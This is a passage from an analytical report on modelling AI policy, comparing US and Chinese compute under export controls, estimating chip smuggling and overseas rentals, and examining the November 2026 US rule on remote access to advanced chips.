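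Jurisdictions seem to copy each other less across national borders. All three American states chose a threshold ten times the EU's. Two years after the EU passed its Act, South Korea was the only country in the twenty-jurisdiction study whose own definitions included a capability trigger like the EU's. One sign of EU influence is a separate Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). As introduced, it would let developers meet its publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements.

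Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments about whether companies would apply EU rules outside the EU. Christoph (2026) compares the AI Act with the EU's data protection law, which led companies to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data. After that, they had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to European customers. Iradukunda (2025) argues, by contrast, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. Making a separate version for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code would tend to apply it worldwide.

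These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different duties. Christoph accepts that the most advanced models may be an exception if the EU eventually requires changes to the models themselves. A company can cheaply write documents for a regulator in one market only, but if it has to change how a model behaves, it must choose between changing the model everywhere, maintaining two versions and staying out of that market. The same strict rule could therefore lead some companies to change their models worldwide and others to avoid the market.

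Kumar and Manning suggest that thresholds could make developers less willing to release the models they cover, but they do not estimate the size of this effect. A company would not avoid the laws by moving a training run out of Europe if it still sold the model there, or by moving a laboratory out of New York if the model still operated in the state. It would also have to give up its customers in those places, and a $1 million penalty is a weak reason to do that. Avoidance is more plausible where compliance would delay a release or require costly changes to the model.

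A modeller can allow for both kinds of behaviour by counting the models that a law covers separately from those that follow its requirements. In the earlier example, EU law covers about 115 of the 165 models. If developers withdrew a tenth of the covered models from Europe, about 104 would remain in scope. If instead nobody withdrew and the developers of 20 of the other 50 models adopted the EU's safety measures anyway, 135 models would follow them, although the law would still cover only 115. These shares are also illustrative, but they show why a modeller can't infer from the number of models in scope how many developers will change what they do.

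## Splitting the world's computing power between blocs

Export controls change how many chips each side gets, whereas compute thresholds regulate what developers do with their chips. A modeller who wants to study export controls therefore has to divide the world's computing power between blocs. Many published models use only two blocs, the United States and China, and report the ratio of US to Chinese compute.

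### The ratio

A country can obtain compute by making chips, importing them lawfully, smuggling them, or renting them in data centres abroad. The American advantage over China is then:

US advantage = (A − T) / (D + M + S + R)

A is the compute the United States would have if China took no American chips, and T is the compute it loses when chips go to China instead. D is China's own production, M its lawful imports, S its smuggled chips and R the compute it rents abroad. If a Chinese company rents a chip from an American cloud provider, the modeller has to subtract that chip from the American total to avoid counting it twice.

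In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the think tank Institute for Progress applied this kind of model to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. It expected American companies to produce chips in 2026 equal to 6.89 million B300s, the best Blackwell chip, and Chinese companies to produce the equivalent of 167,000. It assumed that 75 per cent of the American chips not sent to China would go to the United States and the rest to partner countries. With no sales or smuggling to China, the United States would gain about 31 times as much computing power as China from chips made that year (0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000).

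| Case for 2026 | American chips reaching China (B300-equivalents) | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 0 | 31x |
| No sales, 4% of output smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7x |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 1.1 million | 4.0x |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of its planned output | 2.0 million | 2.4x |
| All American chip companies sell China 45%, and factories cannot expand | 3.1 million | 0.9x |

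In the middle three cases, factories make extra chips to replace the ones China takes, so T is zero. If factories can't make these extra chips, the ratio with smuggling falls only slightly further, to 11.2x. The Institute for Progress did not count any rented compute on the Chinese side.

The ratio is most sensitive when China has little compute, because the formula then divides by a small number. The first 100,000 B300-equivalents to reach China would cut the American advantage from 31x to 19x. Another 100,000 would cut it only from 2.4x to 2.3x if China had already received two million. In the smuggling case the ratio falls by more than 60 per cent, but the American lead in chips shrinks only from 5.0 million B300-equivalents to 4.7 million. A modeller should report both the ratio and the difference, since smuggling looks like the loss of most of the lead if readers see only the ratio,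 and trivial if they see only the difference.

### Precision and demand in the Hopper study

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation and has the same processing speed as the H100, but more and faster memory. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) adapted the Institute for Progress's model to these sales. They estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, the advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

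The range from 21x to 49x comes from an assumption about precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less exact. A B300 performs about 5,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (FP8) and 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers (FP4). Hopper and Huawei chips cannot calculate in FP4. Khan and colleagues assumed that about 70 per cent of American output could benefit from FP4. Tripling the speed of that 70 per cent raises the American total 2.4-fold, which turns 21x into about 50x with the same number of chips.

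The range for unrestricted sales also depends on how many chips China would buy.

| Format that American companies use | Smallest Chinese purchases | Largest Chinese purchases |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 4.0x | 1.3x |
| FP4 | 6.7x | 2.1x |

The study's main text labels both rows FP4, but the lower row of ratios must be for FP8, because American chips gain more from FP4 than Chinese ones do. Its summary also gives the smallest ratio as 1.2x rather than 1.3x.

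Khan and colleagues took their demand cases from the Blackwell study. In the smallest, China would want 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output, the same as its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The middle case, 45 per cent, is based on stockpiling like China's purchases of chipmaking equipment in 2024, and the largest extends that share to all American chip companies. They then reduced the compute China would get for its money by 30 per cent, because H200s are worse value than B300s for training. They also assumed that Chinese subsidies would not exceed $15 billion and that some Blackwell smuggling would continue.

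Demand affects the American advantage more than precision does here. Moving from the smallest purchases to the largest cuts the advantage about threefold, while changing the format alters it by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7. The evidence about precision is also better. Industry experts told the Institute for Progress in 2025 that companies were not yet using FP4 in a way that gave them Blackwell's full speed in training. The FP8 row was therefore the better guide to training at that time, although the FP4 row becomes more relevant as companies learn to use the format.

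The evidence on Chinese demand for Nvidia's H200 chip is mixed. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said he was unsure whether they would buy the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate within China about whether to buy. The orders may also exceed what companies would pay for. At the reported price of $27,000 each, two million chips would cost $54 billion, about as much as Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

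### From 890,000 chips to three million

A rule the US Commerce Department issued in January 2026 caps exports of each chip model to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, estimated that this would allow about 890,000 chips. The Institute for Progress, in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), calculated 817,000 and put the ceiling at about one million.

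The estimates are close because they are based on similar sales data. In January 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) assumed that American customers had bought 85 per cent of two million H200s, half of which is 850,000. The Institute for Progress assumed 75 per cent of a slightly larger total. But CNAS calculated that exports could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if the government approved every type of chip the rule permits, so the ceiling depends heavily on how officials apply the rule.

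In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written before the rule, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) used a much larger figure, three million H200s in 2026, to show the effect of large exports. He estimated that three million would amount to about 9 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produced that year, and would give China more computing power than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than two million in a year without restrictions.

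The true number could also be close to zero. CFR's *New AI Chip Export Policy* argues that the rule would probably block most or all exports if officials applied it faithfully. Exporters have to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. The Institute for Progress found strong evidence that making new H200s would do so. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a Blackwell B200 uses eight. If memory is the bottleneck, each H200 made for China deprives American customers of three-quarters of a B200. That loss is 1.7 times the processing power China gains, so T could be larger than M in the formula.

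### Forecasts of Huawei's output

The effect of H200 sales also depends on how many chips China would have without them. Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, and forecasts of its 2026 output differ widely. The Blackwell study uses two forecasts, one from SemiAnalysis equal to 62,000 B300s and one from Bloomberg equal to 160,000. It averages them and adds 50% for other Chinese companies, which gives the 167,000 in its formula.

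In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, and his high case doubles both. Even in the high case, Huawei's output falls from 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. By contrast, Tom's Hardware reported that before American officials approved the H200 sales, they thought Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, although the company was reportedly preparing to make 600,000.

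The ratios below combine these forecasts with the three export volumes. They use the Blackwell study's figures for American output, take "a few million" to mean three million, and assume no smuggling and no loss of American chips.

| Huawei's output in 2026 (B300-equivalents) | No H200 exports | 890,000 H200s | 1 million H200s | 3 million H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 (SemiAnalysis) | 56x | 16x | 14x | 5.8x |
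| 111,000 (average) | 31x | 13x | 12x | 5.4x |
| 160,000 (Bloomberg) | 22x | 11x | 10x | 5.0x |
| 600,000 (US officials) | 5.7x | 4.6x | 4.4x | 3.1x |

Exporting 890,000 H200s cuts the American advantage by more than two-thirds if Huawei makes few chips, but by only about a fifth if the officials are right. Using the Institute for Progress's figure of one million instead of IAPS's hardly changes the result in any row, but McGuire's three million leaves an advantage of less than 6x under every forecast.

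China's limited memory supply is a reason to doubt the officials' forecast. The Blackwell study estimates that China will make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, and the three million that officials forecast would need about eleven times as much. Bloomberg's forecast, equivalent to about 800,000 of these chips, would also require more memory than China makes. Huawei could make up some of the difference with the Korean memory it stockpiled in 2024, but analysts don't know how much remains.

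Similar export volumes can seem much larger or smaller depending on the baseline. In March 2026 the Institute for Progress wrote that one million chips would be about four times what China could make that year, which implies Chinese output equal to roughly 250,000 H200s. Its earlier study put Chinese output at 167,000 B300-equivalents, or about 630,000 H200s, which would make one million chips only 1.6 times domestic output. IAPS's claim that 890,000 chips would increase China's processing power by more than 250 per cent implies a baseline below 356,000 chips.

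All these ratios compare chips from a single year, but developers can also use the chips they already have. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. That is only about three times as many, before accounting for the higher quality of American chips. A large advantage in new production takes time to change the total. For example, if the United States had 75 units of compute and China had 15, and new production added 93 and 3 respectively, the American advantage would be 31x in new chips but would rise only from 5x to about 9x in the whole stock.

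### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) uses the compute gap to argue for tighter controls, which would benefit the company commercially. The paper assumes that transformative AI will arrive by 2028 and presents two scenarios for that year.

In one scenario, the United States has stopped most smuggling and restricted Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres. It has also disrupted the use of fraudulent accounts for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match the 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States leaves these routes open and loosens its chip controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains influence by adopting AI quickly at home and selling cheaper systems abroad.

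The argument has three main premises. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have enough talent, data and energy, but that a shortage of compute holds them back. It says they have stayed close to American developers by evading controls and by distillation. It also believes that a lead in compute will produce a lead in algorithms, because developers with more chips can run more experiments.

Anthropic cites the same percentages for Huawei's output as McGuire's high case, and an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it strengthened its restrictions. It does not show how an 11-fold advantage becomes a lead of 12 to 24 months. A rough check is possible using McGuire's figure that the compute in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year. If each country's largest run is proportional to its total compute, and both use equally good algorithms,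 then:

lead in months = 12 × ln(US advantage) / ln(4.2)

An 11x compute advantage gives a lead of 20 months, which is within Anthropic's range. A 4x advantage gives about 12 months, and a 1.3x advantage gives about two. Anthropic's claim is therefore consistent with the growth of training compute, if compute determines the lead.

An advantage of threefold to fivefold in installed chips implies a lead of about 9 to 13 months over existing Chinese models, but Anthropic puts the current lead at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. If the real lead is smaller than compute alone implies, distillation could be the reason, but so could rented chips, more efficient training or a decision to use more of the available compute on a few large models. Anthropic cites people in China who say distillation is common, but does not estimate how far behind Chinese models would be without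 it.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He points out that Anthropic's chief executive predicted in January 2025 that such powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and argues that the predicted date keeps moving. He also argues that new technologies take decades to change economies and armies, as electricity did, and that China adopts them more slowly than the United States. Chinese businesses, for example, use cloud computing at about half the American rate.

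These objections mainly concern the value of a lead, so Ding could accept the whole compute calculation and still reject Anthropic's policy. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of 12 to 24 months matters less, and the harms of export controls have more time to build up. Ding thinks these harms could include faster Chinese progress towards an independent chip industry and less cooperation on safety. Khan and colleagues disagree about the chip industry because they expect China to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not it can buy H200s.

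A reader of the newsletter replied that Ding does not take seriously the possibility of very rapid improvement, especially if AI systems help to build their successors. This possibility weakens the comparison with electricity, because a developer could use AI to speed up its own research long before the rest of the economy adopted it, and a small lead could then grow. Ding briefly addresses the point with the example of an OpenAI team that used AI to write all the code for a product and, for a time, had to spend every Friday cleaning up poor output. But that was one early experiment by three engineers, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a leading developer could reorganise its research.

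Ding's objection that Anthropic allows only two futures is more damaging to the paper as a model. Chip access, distillation and the spread of American AI abroad all change together between the two scenarios. If each could go well or badly for the United States, there would be eight combinations, of which Anthropic describes two. A government can't tell from these two whether chip controls would produce a long lead if distillation continued, or whether stopping distillation alone would be enough.

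The compute figures also have less independent support than they appear to. For instance, David Feith's June 2026 testimony, *AI American Dream*, repeats the Institute for Progress's estimates of American and Chinese output, which does not make those estimates more reliable.

### Allies, middle powers and capable models

A ratio of American to Chinese compute leaves out every other country's chips. In the Blackwell study, when no chips go to China, America's partners receive a quarter of American output, or about 1.7 million B300-equivalents. That is ten times China's own production, but none of it counts toward the 31x ratio. If partners rented a tenth of these chips to Chinese users, China's compute would double and the ratio would fall to 15x.

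The size of the American advantage in compute depends on how a model treats countries outside the American and Chinese blocs. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 per cent of advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent. The American advantage is 5x if the other countries stay neutral, 5.7x if all their compute is added to the American share, and 3x if it is all added to China's. Even a fairly small middle power can matter relative to Chinese production. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the chips Huawei made in China that year.

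Allies also affect how many chips China can make. The Blackwell study's forecasts depend on restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* names the Netherlands and Japan as the most important partners in those restrictions. Taiwan and South Korea have also enforced controls, though with loopholes. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that without such restrictions the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. A model that treats Chinese production as a fixed number therefore assumes that several other governments will keep their current policies. A better model would give D one value if they do and a higher one if the Netherlands or Japan leaves the arrangement.

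A country's compute also doesn't directly show how good its models are. Rated speed overstates the performance of some Chinese chips. An Ascend 910C has about 76 per cent of an H100's processing power on paper, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60 per cent as well. A country can also do more with a small amount of compute by concentrating it. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s, less than a third of the number it thinks the rule allows, would give DeepSeek as much compute as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026. China could then train a model on a similar scale to a leading American developer's, even though its total compute would still be many times smaller than America's.

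## Computing power that escapes the rules

Official statistics omit two forms of leakage that appear in the formula for the American advantage: chips smuggled into China (S) and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad (R). Smugglers hide what they do, so modellers start from known cases and guess how many others exist. Rented chips often sit in data centres that anyone can see, but it is hard to work out who uses them.

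Until November 2026 the two also seemed to differ in law. A US rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting out their computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described rental deals as "not clandestine or illicit". Its examples included a $1.2 billion contract that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

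National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now says such rentals have broken the 2023 rule all along. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) reports a narrower claim, that earlier rules already restricted some of them. The same contract might therefore have been lawful until November 2026 or unlawful from the start. A modeller can avoid settling this by sorting leakage by whether the chips are inside or outside China, and recording legal status separately.

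### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes rented chips. Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways, once from the chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from the chips reaching users in China.

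Epoch AI's diversion estimate begins with a database of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and news reports. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90 per cent of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI assumes that China received between half and all of the Supermicro hardware and up to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. It then subtracts about a fifth to allow for inaccurate reports and divides the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks becomes public.

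In a rough version of this calculation, the assumed detection rate matters most. Taking the midpoint for the two large cases and removing a fifth leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If a quarter of smuggling is detected, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the true total is about 600,000. If only a tenth is detected, the total is 1.5 million, and if four-fifths is, it is 190,000. Epoch AI's full diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection alone can produce nearly the whole range.

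Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its assumed range partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It gives the upper end of that range as 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a note. Using 60 per cent would raise the lowest figure in the rough calculation to about 250,000.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, values near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, sales would be 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through these vendors, so the total would be roughly 145,000. Its full resale estimate for both years is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with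 an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI calculates these intervals by Monte Carlo simulation. Like Kumar and Manning, it repeats the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs and takes the middle 90 per cent of the results. It then averages results from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it rests on specific cases.

Averaging the two estimates narrows the interval because a high result from one is often offset by a lower result from the other. This is why the combined lower bound of 290,000 is above the lower bound of either estimate alone. But the narrowing is justified only if their errors are largely independent, and several cases appear in both estimates, so the combined lower bound is less certain than it looks.

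Other estimates of smuggling give less support than they would if they were independent. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of around 140,000 chips for 2024, and Epoch AI built its resale estimate on that work. The newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure when it estimated smuggling in 2025. The CNAS figure for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025 add up to 378,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's 466,000. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, at 452,000 compared with 663,000, because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

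Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a difference this large on a single route makes a very low estimate of total smuggled compute harder to believe.

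Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute equals about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies own about 5 per cent according to Epoch AI's other figures, so adding the smuggled compute would raise their share to about 8 per cent.

### How much Chinese companies rent

*Diversion and resale* leaves out rented compute, and the cloud companies that could count it do not publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* adds that, as far as its author knows, the companies do not give it to the American government either. Analysts have to infer it from data centres, demand, or the total stock of chips that cloud companies own.

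| Method | What it counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's model, November 2026 | Rented clusters large enough to train the most advanced models | About 1.2 million |
| Data centre tracking | Capacity added from January to October 2026 at sites in Johor (Malaysia) and Batam (Indonesia) whose tenants are probably Chinese | About 700,000 |
| Demand minus chips in China | Use that chips inside China cannot explain | About 900,000 |
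| Share of American cloud companies' chips | Rental in any country, including the United States | About 160,000 for each percentage point |

The first two figures come from ChinaTalk, which used Epoch AI's tracking of data centres for the second. The 700,000 is one year's growth at known sites and the 1.2 million is a total, so the two do not conflict. ChinaTalk estimates that rental makes up about a fifth of all Chinese compute (in April it had said more than a third) and a third of the compute suitable for frontier training. It calls these numbers illustrative. Tracking works best for large sites, and about 94 per cent of the tracked overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three places in Johor. Tracking would miss Chinese companies that rent small amounts in ordinary data centres.

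The third figure, rented compute, is calculated by subtraction. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated from demand that China used about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had acquired about 1.2 million through legal imports and its own production, plus 660,000 through smuggling. That leaves about 900,000 for rental, though the dates do not match exactly. The result also depends heavily on the smuggling estimate. The low end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling would leave 1.3 million for rental, and the high end would leave none. A modeller who draws smuggled compute (S) and rented compute (R) at random from separate ranges will miss this connection and produce some worlds in which China has far more compute than it seems to be using.

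The last method starts with the chips that cloud companies own. Five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 16 million H100-equivalents if Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is 3 per cent of the total. Chinese customers would be renting over 600,000 of these if their share were 4 per cent, and over 3 million if it were 20 per cent. Without evidence about the share, this method can support almost any conclusion. It does include rental inside the United States, which a count of sites in Malaysia and Indonesia leaves out.

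The categories can also overlap. Epoch AI allows that up to 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips may have gone to China. If some of them are instead in other data centres abroad, serving Chinese customers, they are rented compute, and a modeller who adds an estimate of rented compute to Epoch AI's total would count them twice.

### The American rental rule

BIS filed a rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo.

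National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 16-bit precision, which is about half as fast, 760 H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform just under 10^25 FLOP. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would total more than 40 times the threshold.

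The rule identifies companies by their ultimate parent, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. It also covers customers of any nationality that train or provide models for such companies, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

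How to add up the compute is less clear. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad notes in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that the threshold might apply to each customer or to all of them together. A data centre that rents 500 H100s to each of three Chinese companies would be under the threshold on the first reading and at almost twice the threshold on the second.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. AnJie Broad calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the data centres must have the licence by then, not just have applied. A model that removes all this compute in November 2026 would therefore do so about three months early.

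The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) commits the agency to reviewing applications case by case. It exempts compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter files reports.

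Enforcement is uncertain for political and legal reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, but BIS has to apply it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The firm also notes that BIS had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed new powers from Congress. If a court decided that BIS lacked the authority to control rental, the rule could lose most of its effect even if officials wanted to enforce it.

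### A Chinese-owned company in Virginia

Suppose a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in a data centre in Virginia. The November rule probably doesn't apply, even though the company is using more than six times the threshold and a rule based on ownership would cover it.

The licence requirement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Sending a chip from an American supplier to a data centre in Virginia involves none of these, although BIS's description of the requirement refers to data centres "wherever located", which seems to include Virginia. The BIS summary refers to "overseas data centers". AnJie Broad reads the rule as applying only outside the United States. ChinaTalk also thinks a Chinese company renting in Virginia is not covered, though it expects BIS to clarify the point.

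| What a Chinese-owned company rents | Does the rental control require a licence? |
|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s in Malaysia from a Malaysian provider | Yes |
| 5,000 H100s in Malaysia from an American provider | Yes, because the exemption for American companies applies only to the separate five-country requirement |
| 5,000 H100s in Japan through a Singaporean subsidiary | Yes, because the ultimate parent is Chinese |
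| 500 H100s in Japan | No, if the data centre has no other such customers |
| 5,000 H100s in Virginia | Probably not |

The rule depends on both who owns the user and where the chips are, so a model needs to record both. A model that treats jurisdiction as a single label, American or Chinese, will get some of these cases wrong. If Chinese companies replaced their Malaysian rentals with chips in Virginia that American companies would otherwise have used, R would stay the same but American companies would have less compute. The rule would then reduce the American advantage, even if every data centre in Malaysia obeyed it. However, the American government could more easily inspect the chips in Virginia or cut off access to them.

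### Months of compute delay

ChinaTalk models the rule's effect as months of compute delay, meaning how much later China's compute reaches a given level than it would have without the rule. The model counts installed compute, including rentals abroad, in clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

The largest unknown is the rule's effective reach, or the share of China's rented compute that it actually stops. This accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. It depends on the rule's legal scope, the share of licence applications that BIS approves, and the share of prohibited compute that leaks through anyway. A simple way to combine them is:

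effective reach = scope × (1 − approval rate) × (1 − leakage rate)

If the rule covers 95 per cent of rented compute, BIS approves licences for 20 per cent of that, and 25 per cent of the remainder leaks, the rule effectively reaches 57 per cent of rented compute. These percentages are illustrative, but some evidence exists for each.

According to ChinaTalk, the rule covers nearly all the visible rented compute suitable for frontier training, but the exemption for recommender systems could narrow that coverage. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS interpreted the exemption broadly and scope fell to 60 per cent, the effective reach in the example would drop from 57 to 36 per cent.

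BIS has so far returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s without approving or refusing them, which suggests caution. The companies wanted the chips for their own data centres in South-East Asia. Leakage is the hardest part to estimate. ChinaTalk points to the criminal investigation of Megaspeed as evidence that compute already reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries. Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of smuggling is discovered, but that is a detection rate and does not show how much compute gets past a rule.

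For each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, ChinaTalk finds that China's frontier compute is delayed by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. A simple calculation shows where a figure of this size could come from. If r is the rented share of frontier compute, e the effective reach and g the yearly growth factor, then:

delay in months = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − r × e)) / ln(g)

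The table is based on ChinaTalk's estimate that a third of China's frontier compute is rented, and on the assumption that this share would stay the same without the rule.

| Effective reach | Delay if compute grows 1.5-fold a year | Delay if compute grows 2.25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 months | 0.5 months |
| 30% | 3.1 months | 1.6 months |
| 50% | 5.4 months | 2.7 months |
| 70% | 7.9 months | 3.9 months |
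| 100% | 12.0 months | 6.0 months |

Stopping 10 per cent of the rented third removes about 3.3 per cent of China's frontier compute, which China needs about a month to make up if its compute grows 1.5-fold a year. Each further 10 points adds slightly more delay, because it removes the same amount from a smaller remainder. The average over the whole range is 1.2 months, close to ChinaTalk's result. Growth of 2.25-fold, the rate Dean projected for the world, would halve the delay unless the rented share rose to a little over half. The estimated delay therefore depends partly on how fast China's other sources of compute are forecast to grow.

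The comparison also depends on what would have happened without the rule. Oracle reportedly cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials expressed concern but before BIS issued the rule. A modeller who includes that lease in the no-rule scenario would count compute that Tencent had already lost as an effect of the rule.

### Why models may not fall as far behind

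A delay in compute may cause a shorter delay in capability. ChinaTalk expects the gap between American and Chinese models to be narrower than the gap in compute. A developer that is behind can adopt methods others have already tested, train on a stronger model's outputs, or use a stolen model. If the rule cuts a developer's compute by a fifth but distillation lets it reach the same level of capability with a fifth fewer operations, its next model need not be late.

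The delay in capability could also be longer than the drop in total compute suggests. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so losing them could shrink China's biggest training runs by more than it shrinks overall compute. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, has found signs that four Chinese developers trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, which ChinaTalk says they could only have rented or smuggled.

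Companies also need chips to serve customers, however they obtained their models, and the threshold of 760 H100s is low enough to cover large deployments. The rule might therefore limit how many people can use China's best model more than it delays that model.

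## Developers that behave differently from one another

A rule that delays China's total compute by six months may hardly affect one Chinese company and stall another. National totals also don't show how large a model anyone in the country can train. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so a chip that one company is using for its own work adds nothing to a rival's run. Even a single company can't always combine all its chips in one training run. Dean estimates that OpenAI was renting the equivalent of 460,000 H100s by the end of 2024, but doubts that it could use many more than 100,000 in one. The chips came from at least three providers, and the links between their data centres were probably too weak to train one model across them.

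### Concentration

Concentration is the share of a country's compute that its largest project controls:

largest project = national compute × concentration

Suppose country A has 100 units of compute, divided equally among five developers. Country B has 40 units and puts three-quarters of them into one national project. A's largest project has 20 units and B's has 30. Although A has two and a half times as much compute, B has the larger project whenever it puts more than half of its compute into one.

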